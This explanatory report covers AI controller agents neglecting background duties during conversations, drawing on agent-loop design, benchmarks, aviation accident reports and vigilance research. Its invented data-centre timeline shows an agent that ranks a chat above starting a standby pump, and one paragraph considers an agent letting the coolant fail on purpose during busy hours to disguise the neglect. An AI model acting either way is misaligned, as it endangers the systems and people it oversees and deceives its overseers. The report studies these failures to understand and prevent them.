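# Attention Diversion in AI Controllers: Neglected Background Duties During Live Interactions

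## What attention diversion is and where an AI agent can lose a duty

Attention diversion is a failure in which an AI agent does a standing duty late, or not at all, because a conversation or request in progress takes up its turns, time or reasoning. It affects AI controllers, which are AI agents with standing responsibility for a system, such as a cooling plant, or for other agents, such as a group of coding agents. A controller has background duties, which it must keep performing without anyone asking each time. Often it also has live interactions, in which somebody is waiting for a reply. The failure becomes dangerous when a critical event (a change in the monitored system that needs a response before a deadline) occurs during a conversation.

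An agent that manages a data centre's cooling might check the coolant flow every 30 seconds, which takes 3 seconds, and sort new alarms every 60 seconds, which takes 10. It also talks with an engineer, and each of its answers takes 45 seconds. The two duties take only 16 seconds of each minute, but an answer lasts longer than the interval between coolant checks, so a check can come due while the agent is answering and be delayed or missed.

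### The agent loop

A language model only generates text, so developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a program, called the harness, that feeds it input and carries out its requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The harness assembles a prompt from the instructions, the history and the user's new message, and sends it to the model (a model call). The model returns either a final reply to the user or a tool call, which is a request to run something such as a shell command or a sensor query. After a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final reply. In each call, the prompt and the model's output must together fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens (word fragments) the model can handle at once.

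The word "turn" has two meanings in this literature. For Bolin, a turn is the whole process from the user's message to the agent's reply, which can include hundreds of tool calls. In Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, a turn is a single round trip of model output and tool results. A duty that has to wait for the end of a turn may wait seconds under Anthropic's definition and an hour under Bolin's. Here, "turn" has Bolin's meaning, and "step" means one round trip.

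An agent learns about changes in the outside world by polling, which means checking a source at intervals, or by notification, when the source or the harness alerts it. Microsoft Research's *Tell me when* reports that frequent polling wastes tokens, infrequent polling delays the alert, and agents are bad at choosing between them, either giving up after a few attempts or filling their context window with repeated checks. *The Agent Board* (2026), a design for coordinating long-lived agents, calculates that an agent checking every p seconds over a wait of T seconds uses T/p turns, while an agent that sleeps until an event wakes it uses two, one to set up the watch and one to resume, however long the wait. For an hour of coolant checks at 30-second intervals, polling would take 120 turns and notification would take 2.

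Polling can also miss changes that happen between two polls, a limitation listed in *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a specification for reporting agents' states. For example, a pump that stalls just after one coolant check and recovers just before the next can leave no trace in the readings. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can avoid this with a background script that watches the source and streams each new line of output to the agent.

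In attention diversion, "attention" means how an agent allocates its turns and time. Engineers also use the word for a calculation in transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. As a transformer processes each token, it compares that token with others in its context and computes weights that set how much each of them contributes. These weights can't supply a sensor reading if the agent never had a free turn to read the sensor. The two senses are sometimes mixed. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models bring up earlier information at the right later moment, describes "attention hijacking" by a competing request. Its evidence is a fall in correct reminders, which is a measure of behaviour rather than of attention weights.

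### One missed coolant fault

The following timeline is invented, but real systems have the features that make each lapse possible. Times are in seconds from the start of a quiet minute.

| Second | What happens | Where the duty slips |
|---|---|---|
| 0–13 | The agent checks the coolant (normal) and sorts the alarms. | |
| 15 | The engineer asks about room for a new rack. The agent works on its answer until second 60. | |
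| 20 | A pump fails, and the racks will overheat and shut down at second 140. The pump's vibration sensor registers the fault but sends no notification, and the agent never queries it. | The signal never enters the context |
| 30 | A coolant check falls due and waits behind the answer. | The signal enters too late |
| 60–73 | The agent runs the overdue check and the alarm round. Both show low flow. | |
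| 73–118 | The engineer has a follow-up question. The agent answers it and does nothing about the flow. | The signal is present but the agent does not act on it |
| 118–121 | The next check shows the flow still falling. The agent notes in its reasoning that it should start the standby pump, and decides to answer the engineer's latest question before doing so. | The agent recognises the duty and ranks it below the conversation |
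| 140 | The racks shut down. | |
| 166 | The agent finishes its answer and starts the standby pump. | |

The vibration signal never reached the model because nobody had arranged a notification for it and the agent did not check. The same can happen in *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark with simulated environments that change while the agent works. Only events on a whitelist can trigger notifications, and the agent must check for anything else. A model failed this way in *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026), which tests what psychologists call prospective memory, the ability to carry out an intended action at the right later time without being asked again. The agent works through a simulated week of everyday activities, and 11 channels, such as the clock and the email inbox, stay hidden until it queries them. In one run, a task became due through a notice on the library-hold channel, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4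 never queried that channel and did nothing. Better reasoning about the visible scene would not have helped, since nothing in it pointed to the task.

Delays come mostly from the harness. *Agensh* (2026), a system for as many as 1,024 cooperating agents, holds events that arrive during a turn until a later turn. Claude Code handles scheduled work similarly. According to Anthropic, its scheduler checks for due tasks every second but queues them at low priority, and a task that comes due while Claude is busy waits until the current turn ends. This delay is tolerable for many purposes when answers take 45 seconds, but during a coding turn of several hundred tool calls it could last longer than almost any physical fault. The wait is shorter if new information can enter between steps, as in *Gaia2*, where queued notifications join the context at the start of each step. User input sometimes reaches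 the agent sooner than sensor data does. Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026) note in *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* that the latest coding harnesses let a user steer the agent with extra input while it is still reasoning.

Between seconds 73 and 118, the low reading was in the context but the agent did not use it. This lapse most resembles human absent-mindedness, and Zhang and colleagues built their test around it. In one of their scenarios, a user mentions a cello in the trunk of a taxi and, many exchanges later, says they have arrived. The model should then remind the user about the cello. Zhang and colleagues also asked direct questions about the same facts in the same dialogues. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered at least 98% of these correctly with up to 100,000 tokens of context, but its rate of unprompted reminders fell from above 90% to below 40% as the context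 grew. Because the model could still retrieve the facts, ordinary forgetting cannot explain the fall.

In a related lapse, the agent does forget the duty. When the context window fills up, harnesses replace older history with a summary, and Anthropic warns that the summary may omit specific instructions from early in the conversation. The coolant reading would then be in the context without the rule that makes it urgent. Anthropic advises keeping persistent rules in a file that the harness resends with every request.

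The lapse at second 118 differs from the earlier ones because the agent already knew what was due. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats recognising that an intention is due and issuing the action as separate stages. Its system, PRO-MEMORY, puts the agent's proposals in response to the current observation first and gives actions from remembered intentions whatever room remains. Where the interface allows one action at a time, an ordinary response can therefore displace a recognised duty. The system keeps the duty pending and can raise it again later. That suits the everyday assistance it was designed for, such as sharing slides once someone has approved them, but a failing pump leaves less time for delay. In the data-centre example, the model ranks actions in its reasoning, which an operator will find harder to inspect than a line of code.

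### Incompetence and deliberate neglect

Missing the coolant fault is not attention diversion if the agent cannot read a flow chart or wants the racks to fail. To distinguish incompetence from diversion, an evaluator can keep the duty the same and vary the load, meaning the amount and difficulty of the work that competes for the agent's attention. A diverted agent misses the fault only when the engineer is talking, whereas an incompetent agent also misses it on a quiet night.

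Zhang and colleagues ran this comparison. Each scenario has a clean version and an overloaded one, in which the user's final message keeps its wording but gains an unrelated request. The most relevant result comes from a variant in which the user asked in advance for a reminder, which is closest to an assigned duty. On scenarios about keeping track of a changed state, such as an object left somewhere, GPT-4.1 gave the reminder in 100% of clean cases and 60.2% of overloaded ones. The model could do the task, so the competing request alone accounts for the loss. Stronger reasoning makes the gap much smaller. GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting fell from 98.2% to 91.6% across the whole benchmark, where the user had not asked for a reminder. All of these reminders were conversational, though, and none of the models had equipment to run.

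Load is a weaker test for deliberate neglect. An agent with some reason to let the coolant fail might do so on a quiet night, which would expose it, but it might also wait for a busy hour and leave a log identical to the timeline above. Distinguishing that agent from a distracted one requires evidence about their aims, which a count of late checks can't provide.

### Does software get tired?

Many people expect machines to be good at this kind of work. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists "24/7 vigilance without fatigue" among the advantages of language models over human monitors. The paper describes a control design for machines that process flexible film as it runs between rollers. A model's weights do not change with the time of day, and monitoring in this design starts with a simple calculation, in which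 the system raises a flag when performance drifts more than two standard deviations from its baseline. The monitoring agent has no other job, since other agents tune the controllers and write the code, and no engineer interrupts it with questions. The expectation is reasonable under these conditions, but the paper's simulated trials measured how well the controllers held tension and speed, not how reliably the monitor kept watch.

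The opposite expectation is that an agent with a single stream of turns can neglect the coolant in its first minute of service, without any fatigue, because of how its loop works. Yakushev and colleagues point out that language-model agents read, think, act and repeat, while a monitoring system keeps receiving new inputs. They write that such agents "were built for sequences and trained on turn-based interaction". *Overhearing LLM Agents* (Zhu and Callison-Burch, 2025), a survey of agents that listen in on people and help unasked, similarly observes that many agents rest on the assumption that users will invoke them only when they need help.

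Some results look like fatigue. Microsoft Research tested agents on simulated web pages where they had to wait for an event. The success rate was high for waits of 30 seconds or a minute, but 5.6% for waits of an hour. Microsoft Research attributes such failures to badly timed checks and overfull context windows. Nobody was talking to these agents, so the result is not evidence of diversion, but it is a reason not to assume that a general-purpose agent will watch around the clock just because it cannot tire.

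The claim by Li and colleagues may well hold for a monitor that does nothing else, but that doesn't mean it holds for an agent that also takes questions. A model also doesn't have to run as a single stream. Yakushev and colleagues ran several streams of one model side by side with shared memory, and researchers have tried such foreground and background designs as one remedy.

### Counting misses and false alarms

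A miss is a failure to act when action was due, and a false alarm is an action when none was due. Suppose the coolant system has 10 faults in a year that require the standby pump. The agent starts the pump 8 times, and 6 of those starts respond to a real fault. The agent has 6 hits, 4 misses and 2 false alarms. Precision is the share of its actions that were right, 6 out of 8, or 75%. Recall is the share of due actions that it took, 6 out of 10, or 60%.

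Either number is easy to inflate. An agent that acts only when it is certain will have high precision, and one that starts the pump at every check will have perfect recall. Liu and Gabriel therefore use F1 as their main score, which combines the two:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

For the agent above, that gives 12/18, or 0.67. The table compares it with two other agents that face the same 10 faults. The last one starts the pump 100 times, whether or not there is a fault.

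| Agent | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 6 | 4 | 2 | 75% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Eager | 8 | 2 | 6 | 57% | 80% | 0.67 |
| Indiscriminate | 10 | 0 | 90 | 10% | 100% | 0.18 |

F1 can identify the indiscriminate agent but cannot distinguish the cautious one from the eager one, because the formula weights misses and false alarms equally. In a data centre, an unneeded pump start wastes some electricity, but a missed fault can take down the racks, so most operators would want the eager agent.

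Late actions need their own rule. Liu and Gabriel count a task as late if the agent does it one step after its cue or, for a task set by the clock, within 60 simulated minutes of the target time. They count it as missed if it is still undone at the end of the day. That standard is sensible for a library email, but it would also count the standby pump as late rather than missed when the agent started it at second 166, 26 seconds after the racks had gone down.

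## Accident investigations of distracted operators

The most detailed records of attention diversion come from accidents involving people. Aviation investigators have radar tracks, recorded phone lines and cockpit voice recordings, so they can often establish to the second what someone was doing when a critical event began. None of the accidents below involved an AI agent, but the operators' work was structured much like the cooling agent's, in that they had a standing duty to watch something while, usually, someone or something else needed a response.

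### The Hudson River collision, 2009

On 8 August 2009 a small Piper airplane and a sightseeing helicopter collided over the Hudson River, killing all nine people aboard. The Piper had left Teterboro Airport in New Jersey less than five minutes earlier. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Midair Collision Over Hudson River* (2010), the air traffic controller at Teterboro was responsible for warning the Piper's pilot about nearby traffic until handing the flight over to neighbouring Newark airport, which managed the airspace the pilot wanted to climb into.

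To hand over an aircraft, an air traffic controller passes its radar label to the next controller and then tells the pilot to change to that controller's radio frequency. The Teterboro controller passed the label just after 11:50:02. By 11:50:17 he had dealt with a possible conflict with another helicopter, and the NTSB found that he should then have told the pilot to change frequency. At 11:50:32 he phoned airport operations about something unrelated to his work.

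The Teterboro controller kept working during the phone call, which lasted 2 minutes and 38 seconds. At 11:51:17 he told the pilot to turn left towards the river, which was another chance to complete the handover. At 11:52:19 he told the pilot to contact Newark on 127.85 megahertz. The pilot read this back as 127.8. Pilots repeat instructions so that controllers can catch such errors, but the controller did not correct this one. The NTSB blamed the phone call and other transmissions at that moment, since Newark's controller had called at the same second and talked over the readback. The Newark controller wanted the Piper to turn southwest, away from the traffic over the river. The Teterboro controller asked him to repeat the message, then radioed the pilot at 11:52:37 and 11:52:48. He got no answer, most likely because the pilot had already changed to the wrong frequency. The phone call ended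 at 11:53:10, four seconds before the collision.

Between 11:52:33 and 11:53:24, the radar system generated 11 conflict alerts for the two aircraft, which went to both Teterboro and Newark. These visual and audible alerts warn that aircraft are getting too close, but neither air traffic controller remembered seeing or hearing one. The Teterboro controller's personal call does not fully explain this, because the Newark controller had the same alerts and the NTSB mentions no personal call at his end. The NTSB had already asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 2006 to redesign the system so that it would reliably direct attention to a hazard. The FAA replied that it was working to reduce false alarms, which can weaken people's response to real ones.

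The human backup was a supervisor, who had not corrected the same air traffic controller for an earlier personal call at 11:35. During that call, a Learjet pilot had to radio three times for permission to taxi. At about 11:44 the supervisor signed off for a break and left the tower on a personal errand. The NTSB concluded that the controller might not have made the second call if the supervisor had dealt with the first.

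Overload does not explain the lapses either. The Teterboro controller had only four aircraft to handle, and FAA rules required him to "give first priority to separating aircraft and issuing safety alerts". He had worked at the tower for most of the previous nine years. A developer who writes a similar rule into an AI controller's instructions is relying on a safeguard that failed here even though the human controller was experienced and his workload was light.

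The NTSB listed the Teterboro controller's phone call second in its two-part probable cause, after the limits of "see and avoid", the principle that pilots should look out for each other. From the Piper's cockpit, the helicopter was a small, almost motionless object against the buildings of Manhattan until about five seconds before impact. The NTSB also listed three contributing factors: the pilots' poor use of their traffic displays, the FAA's handover procedures, and rules that did not separate aircraft by height in that corridor. When the controller gave the Piper's pilot the Newark frequency, the helicopter had only just taken off and was not yet on radar, so even a fully attentive controller could not have warned him about it then. The late handover and uncorrected readback were harmful because they cut the pilot off from the one controller who was trying to move him out of the way.

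### One air traffic controller at two workstations: Überlingen, 2002

In the collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, the interaction that competed for the controller's attention was part of his job. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo jet, both under the control of the Zurich air traffic control centre, collided at almost 35,000 feet, killing all 71 people aboard. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), describes a night shift of two controllers, one of whom went to rest in a lounge at about 21:15, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Neither controller knew that a delayed Airbus would soon need guidance into the small airport of Friedrichshafen.

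The controller who stayed had to work at two adjacent stations, rolling his chair from one to the other. The first covered all of Zurich's airspace and the second the approach to Friedrichshafen. Each station had its own radio frequency. Crews on one frequency could not hear crews on the other, so they sometimes spoke at the same time. He often failed to respond, or responded only after a crew had repeated its call.

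Technicians were also changing the centre's systems that night, which disabled the visual conflict alert and, from 21:23 (all times are in UTC), the main phone lines to neighbouring centres. The backup phone system had a fault, and the controller's seven attempts to call Friedrichshafen about the Airbus all failed.

| Time | The two jets | Competing work and outside help |
|---|---|---|
| 21:29:50 | The Boeing reaches 36,000 feet. | |
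| 21:30:11 | The Tupolev's crew makes contact, also at 36,000 feet and about 64 nautical miles from the Boeing. The air traffic controller does not notice the conflict. | |
| 21:30:52 | | The late Airbus appears on the approach display at about this time. |
| 21:33:24 | | A conflict alert goes off in Karlsruhe, a neighbouring centre. From 21:33:36 staff there try 11 times to phone Zurich. |
| 21:33:49 | This is the last moment at which an order for a normal descent would keep the jets far enough apart. | |
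| 21:34:49 | He tells the Tupolev to descend. | |
| 21:34:56 | Collision-avoidance systems on board tell the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. | |
| 21:35:00 | Zurich's computer issues an audible conflict alert. Nobody in the room hears it. | |
| 21:35:03 | He repeats the order to the Tupolev, sees it descending and considers the problem solved. | The Airbus calls again, and he turns to the other workstation. |
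| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew radios that it is descending. He does not hear. | He is dealing with the Airbus. |
| 21:35:32 | The jets collide. | |

The air traffic controller lost track of the duty twice. The first lapse was longer. For more than three and a half minutes after the Tupolev's first call, an ordinary instruction would have been enough to separate the aircraft, but according to the BFU he was concentrating on the Airbus and the failed phone calls. The second lapse came after he had instructed the Tupolev to descend. He treated the duty as finished once it began to comply, although the Boeing was descending too. This lapse less clearly changed the outcome, because his radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds and would not have shown the Boeing's descent until 21:35:24, eight seconds before the collision. The radio call he missed came only five seconds before that radar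 update.

An extra systems manager was in the room, but nobody had told the air traffic controller what that person was there to do. The controller also had an assistant who could have taken over the phone calls, but according to the BFU, he was too busy to consider delegating them. The same problem could arise in any design that expects an AI controller to recognise that it has too much to do and pass some of the work to another agent.

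The controller's duties were hard to reconcile. Zurich's manual required "unrestricted attention" for guiding an aircraft to its final approach, yet he was also responsible for all other traffic. The BFU found that he had misjudged his priorities, but also that he could not have done all of these tasks safely.

The investigation found two immediate causes. Air traffic control noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew followed the order to descend after their collision-avoidance system had told them to climb. It also found two underlying causes, which were contradictory international rules about such systems and management's failure to ensure continuous staffing at night. If the Tupolev had climbed as its system advised, the late instruction would probably not have led to a collision.

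### Combined positions near Reagan National Airport, 2025

On 29 January 2025, a regional jet and an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. One air traffic controller was handling both the airplanes and the helicopters. Other staff were present, so the tower could have assigned the two jobs to two people, whereas in Zurich one person was left with several jobs because a colleague was resting.

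The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) concluded that keeping the control positions combined had increased the controller's workload and harmed his performance and awareness of the traffic, and that the tower should have separated them. About 90 seconds before the collision, he had 12 aircraft on his frequencies, seven airplanes and five helicopters. In the final two minutes, he and the aircraft exchanged 29 radio transmissions, or about one every four seconds.

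One of his omissions closely matches the missed reminders in tests of prospective memory. About two minutes before the collision, he warned the helicopter about the jet and intended to warn the jet about the helicopter later, but other aircraft kept needing his attention. He had still not given the second warning when a conflict alert began 26 seconds before impact.

This time the controller responded only six seconds after the alert began. He asked the helicopter's crew whether they could see the jet, then told them to pass behind it. One of the helicopter's pilots pressed a transmit switch for 0.8 seconds during this instruction, which blocked the words "pass behind". The crew answered that they had the aircraft in sight, though they were probably looking at a different one. The controller accepted this and was talking to another airplane when the helicopter and jet collided. He had detected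 the conflict, but the NTSB thought he should have warned both crews of the danger and ordered them to change course.

The controller had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the accident and had considered asking for the positions to be split, but he decided against it when a helicopter left the area. When traffic rose again, he did not ask. His supervisor, whose job included making that decision, later said there had been no need because they had only had one helicopter at a time, but the NTSB counted five at the earlier peak. The supervisor had been in that role for more than two hours without a break, which the board judged had probably made him less alert. An assistant was supposed to be watching for conflicts but was writing down what the helicopters were doing, a task the board said could have waited.

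The evidence that a second person would have prevented the accident is weaker. The board said only that with one, the helicopter "might" have received a better and earlier warning. Some of the tower's controllers preferred the combined arrangement because one person could see all the traffic and did not have to coordinate with a colleague. Dividing work between two AI agents would have the same drawback. According to the local news outlet KION, investigators considered the tower adequately staffed and said that staffing levels alone had not caused the crash.

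The probable cause begins with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path and its failure to act on warnings about the risk. It also includes the air traffic system's reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other, the helicopter crew's failure to do so, and the Army's failure to explain altimeter errors to its pilots. The combined controller positions are a further causal factor, along with the lack of any method for assessing risk during a shift.

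### Cockpit distractions and the sterile cockpit rule

Pilots can neglect a background duty even when several of them share a cockpit. On 29 December 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 was approaching Miami when the nose wheel indicator light failed to come on. They levelled off at 2,000 feet over the Everglades, set the autopilot and tried to fix the light. The autopilot stopped holding altitude, probably because somebody had leaned on the control column, and the aircraft began a slow descent. A chime sounded, but nobody reacted. An air traffic controller saw an altitude reading of 900 feet and asked how things were "coming along". The crew said they wanted to turn back towards the airport, and he did not press them about their altitude. The aircraft crashed, killing 101 people.

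The wheel had been down all along. In its 1973 report, the NTSB attributed the accident to the crew's failure to monitor their instruments in the last four minutes of the flight, and to their preoccupation with the light. The air traffic controller's question might have saved the flight if it had mentioned the altitude, but as worded it could also apply to the problem the crew was already thinking about.

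On 21 October 2009, the two pilots of Northwest Airlines Flight 188, flying from San Diego to Minneapolis, got out their laptops and began discussing a new crew scheduling system. They were out of radio contact for more than an hour and flew over 100 miles past their destination. The autopilot kept the aircraft steady, so nothing about the flight itself alerted them. They noticed when a flight attendant called to ask when they would land. No one was hurt. The NTSB again blamed a failure to monitor, this time because of conversation and activities unrelated to the flight.

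Aviation's best-known rule against such distractions is the FAA's "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981. It followed accidents such as the 1974 crash of Eastern Air Lines Flight 212 in Charlotte, whose crew had been chatting about unrelated subjects during an approach in fog. Under the rule, airline crews may not do anything that is not needed for the safe operation of the aircraft during critical phases of flight, which are taxiing, take-off, landing and all other flying below 10,000 feet, except cruise. Prohibited activities include meals, nonessential conversation and announcements about the sights, and captains may not permit them either.

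The sterile cockpit rule bans nonessential conversation below a set altitude, so pilots do not have to judge mid-conversation whether talking has become dangerous. A harness could do something similar for an AI controller by holding back users' messages while an alarm is active.

But the rule covers only part of the problem. It did not apply to the Northwest pilots, who were cruising far above 10,000 feet, and the FAA later banned personal use of laptops and wireless devices at the controls throughout a flight. It would not have stopped the Eastern 401 crew from working on the light, which was a legitimate safety concern. A similar rule for air traffic controllers would not have helped in Zurich, where the Airbus needed guidance. When both tasks are essential, someone has to be free to keep watching. Two-pilot crews now divide the work for this reason. The NTSB describes a "pilot flying",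 who avoids anything that would divert attention from flying, and a "pilot monitoring", who often handles the radio.

### One alarm among thousands

In two further cases, the volume of alarms alone was enough to hide the critical event. On 24 July 1994, a lightning storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. A valve stuck shut while the control system showed it as open, and liquid built up in a vessel that had no other outlet. About five hours after the disruption began, a pipe failed and released about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons, which exploded. Twenty-six people had minor injuries.

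Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that two operators had faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. It criticised the number of alarms and how poorly the system ranked them. It found that the displays did not help the operators understand the state of the whole plant, and that their training had not prepared them for a long disturbance. The operators were working hard on the right system but did not have time to work out which alarms mattered.

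Something similar happened on 4 May 2018 at Telstra, the company that connects calls to Triple Zero, Australia's emergency number. After a cable was damaged, more than 1,400 emergency calls failed to get through. A key alarm was one of about 26,000, which would have taken a person more than seven hours to read at one per second. Software can read faster, but every alarm passed to a language model takes up part of its context window, and an agent that has to respond to each one can fall behind as the refinery's operators did.

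In these two cases, the work that crowded out the critical signal was itself monitoring, so neither is attention diversion in the strict sense. They show that protecting an operator from conversation is not enough if the monitored system can produce an unlimited number of demands. In the Hudson case, by contrast, there were few aircraft and the alerts were about the right danger, but nobody remembered the alerts.

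### What accident reports cannot show

Accident reports leave out the distractions that did no harm. Suppose that air traffic controllers spend 10% of their time on personal calls, and that 10% of collisions happen during those calls. The calls would then add no risk. If controllers spent only 1% of their time on calls, the same share of collisions would mean that a minute on the phone was about 11 times as dangerous as a minute off it. An investigation can establish that a controller was on the phone during a collision, but not how much of their time controllers spend on the phone.

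The earlier call at Teterboro is a rare example of that missing data. It involved the same person and a similar conversation, and its visible effect was that a Learjet pilot had to ask three times for permission to taxi. Without the collision 17 minutes later, the call would probably not have appeared in any report. Northwest 188 injured no one and became famous only because an airliner that stays silent for an hour alarms many people. Similar data are missing for combined positions. Towers may have combined them on many nights without incident, and a single collision can't show how much the practice raises the risk.

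Investigators also have to infer where an operator's attention was. In the Washington case, the NTSB inferred it from which aircraft the air traffic controller was talking to, citing research that found voice communications reliably draw attention to the aircraft involved. That is reasonable, but a person can talk to one aircraft while looking at another. People who do not remember an alert may never have noticed it, or may have forgotten it in the shock that followed. In Zurich, the evidence that the audible alert sounded consists of a computer's record and later technical checks that found no fault. The BFU afterwards recommended recording speech and background noise at air traffic controllers' workstations, as is already done in cockpits.

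Hindsight also makes a critical event look more obvious than it was. The people who calculated the 21:33:49 deadline at Überlingen knew which two aircraft would collide, and when. The air traffic controller had a display of ordinary flights and printed flight strips that did not reveal the conflict. Knowing the outcome also affects where investigators begin their account. Johnson's *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (2004), written for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, points out that the summary timeline in the BFU's appendix starts less than 14 minutes before the collision and follows events in the two cockpits. It leaves out the planning of the maintenance work that took away the phones and the visual alert. Johnson therefore started a new timeline when the two air traffic controllers came on duty, almost four hours before the collision, and later decided that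 this was still too late.

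## Experiments and field studies on people who monitor

Researchers can use experiments to measure how often a distraction does no harm, which they can't learn from accident reports. They give the same duty to people with and without competing work and count the misses in both conditions. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1940s.

Some of the causes found in these studies are biological, such as tiredness and low arousal (the body's state of alertness), and an AI model has neither. Others are structural, meaning that several sources compete for one stream of decisions, as they do in an AI controller that works through a single loop. Only the structural causes give a reason to expect the same failures in such a controller, and they can't be used to predict how large the failures would be.

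### The vigilance decrement

During the Second World War, British airmen who watched radar screens for submarines missed more of them as their watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth for help, and he turned the task into a laboratory exercise, the Clock Test. Participants watched a six-inch pointer move around a blank white face in equal steps, one per second. Twelve times in 20 minutes the pointer skipped a step, and participants had to report each skip. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) describes groups who watched for one hour, for two hours, or for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

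Accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and then more slowly for the rest of a two-hour period, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Academies book on teams such as tank crews. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. A half-hour break fully restored accuracy.

One of Mackworth's groups watched the clock while waiting for instructions by telephone. The only message came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Waiting for the call made their performance worse overall, although it improved sharply once the message arrived. This is the condition closest to attention diversion, but nobody held a conversation, and the message was an encouragement. Another group had a second display showing when an aircraft was supposedly in a danger zone, where they should expect more signals, but this made no difference.

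Researchers still disagree about why people miss more signals. Signal detection theory separates an observer's sensitivity, the ability to tell a signal from a non-signal, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the observer needs before reporting one. The usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose an observer reports 85% of signals and wrongly reports 5% of non-signals, which gives a d′ of 2.68. An hour later the observer reports only 75% of signals. If false alarms are still at 5%, d′ has fallen to 2.32, so sensitivity is worse. If false alarms have fallen to 2.2%, d′ is still 2.68, and the observer has only become more reluctant to report.

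Two studies published in 1963 disagreed about why people detect fewer signals the longer they watch, one finding lost sensitivity and the other a stricter criterion for reporting a signal. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, follows the dispute to the present. Some recent critics argue that many modern tests are too easy to settle it. When people make almost no false alarms at the start, the rate cannot fall much further, so growing caution looks like lost sensitivity. People may also stop watching for a while. According to the review, no single explanation is likely to cover every case.

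Studies of sleep and stimulants show that the decline in vigilance is partly biological. *Sleep Deprivation and Vigilant Attention* reports that sleep deprivation slows responses, causes lapses of more than half a second and steepens the decline within a session. The 2025 review also describes a vigilance decrement in jumping spiders that caffeine reduced. Dolphins, which can sleep with one half of the brain at a time, kept detecting a target tone for at least 120 hours. These findings give no reason to expect a language model's performance to decline after half an hour.

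Growing caution about reporting signals may instead come from learning, which does not require fatigue. A 1978 analysis of 30 studies suggested that people begin by expecting too many signals, then report fewer as they learn how rare signals are. An AI controller might also grow more cautious if hundreds of normal coolant readings stayed in its context, but if it began every check with a fresh context, it would have no earlier readings to learn from.

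In experiments where people watched between 6 and 36 sources, their performance declined little or not at all over several hours, but they missed signals throughout. An AI controller could do the same, so a test that measures only decline over time could pass an agent that has been missing faults from the start.

### Dual-task interference

Even short tasks can delay each other. In a typical experiment, a person hears a tone and presses a key, then sees a second signal that needs a different response. As the gap between the signals shrinks, the second response takes longer, while the first often changes little. Pashler (1994), in *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks*, reviews decades of such experiments and concludes that people can usually choose only one response at a time.

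Pashler compares this bottleneck to a bank with one teller. The second customer has to wait if the first dawdles at the window, but loses no time if the first counts the money slowly after leaving it. The second customer can also fill in a deposit slip slowly while the teller is busy, without finishing any later.

Pashler and a colleague tested the second of these predictions in 1994. Participants answered the first signal with either one keypress or a sequence of three, and the second signal with a spoken word. The three-key sequence took 489 milliseconds longer to complete but delayed the spoken response by only 64 milliseconds. Most of the waiting therefore came from choosing the first response rather than carrying it out. Other experiments found that people could search a display for a familiar shape while choosing a response to something else.

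Long practice at a task does not necessarily remove the delay. In *Central interference in driving*, participants in a simulator braked when the lights of the car ahead came on, and reported how many times another signal had occurred. They braked more slowly when the two signals came closer together, even though braking is a familiar action.

Schumacher, Seymour and colleagues (2001) present the main challenge to a fixed bottleneck in *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance*. They trained eight students to name the pitch of a tone aloud while pressing a key to show the position of a circle. The students were told to give the tasks equal priority, could respond in either order and earned cash for speed. After about 2,000 trials of each task, doing both together slowed the keypress by 4 milliseconds and the spoken response by 11, differences that could easily be due to chance.

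Schumacher and colleagues then told the same students to treat the tone as more important and always answer it first, and the delay came back. They concluded that the interference in such experiments can come from cautious scheduling of the work rather than from a fixed limit of the brain. In a third experiment, with a harder keypress task, some participants learned to do both tasks at almost full speed, but others were still clearly slower when doing both.

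Dual-task interference applies more directly to an AI controller than the vigilance decrement does, because both sides of the dispute attribute the delay to how the work is organised rather than to tiredness. If a harness always lets the agent finish its answer before it reads the coolant, the check has to wait, as a customer waits for a busy teller, and a faster coolant sensor would not shorten that wait. The size of the effect does not transfer, because people lose fractions of a second and the cooling agent's answers take 45 seconds. Schumacher and colleagues' results are also a reason not to treat the delay as inevitable, because a developer can change the order in which the harness runs tasks.

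### Attentional tunnelling

A person can also stay with one task for too long when nothing forces them to. Psychologists call this attentional tunnelling, which means giving one source or task more attention than is sensible given the risks elsewhere. Wickens (2005), in *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management*, lists several conditions that can produce it, including compelling three-dimensional displays, working on a fault and too much trust in automation.

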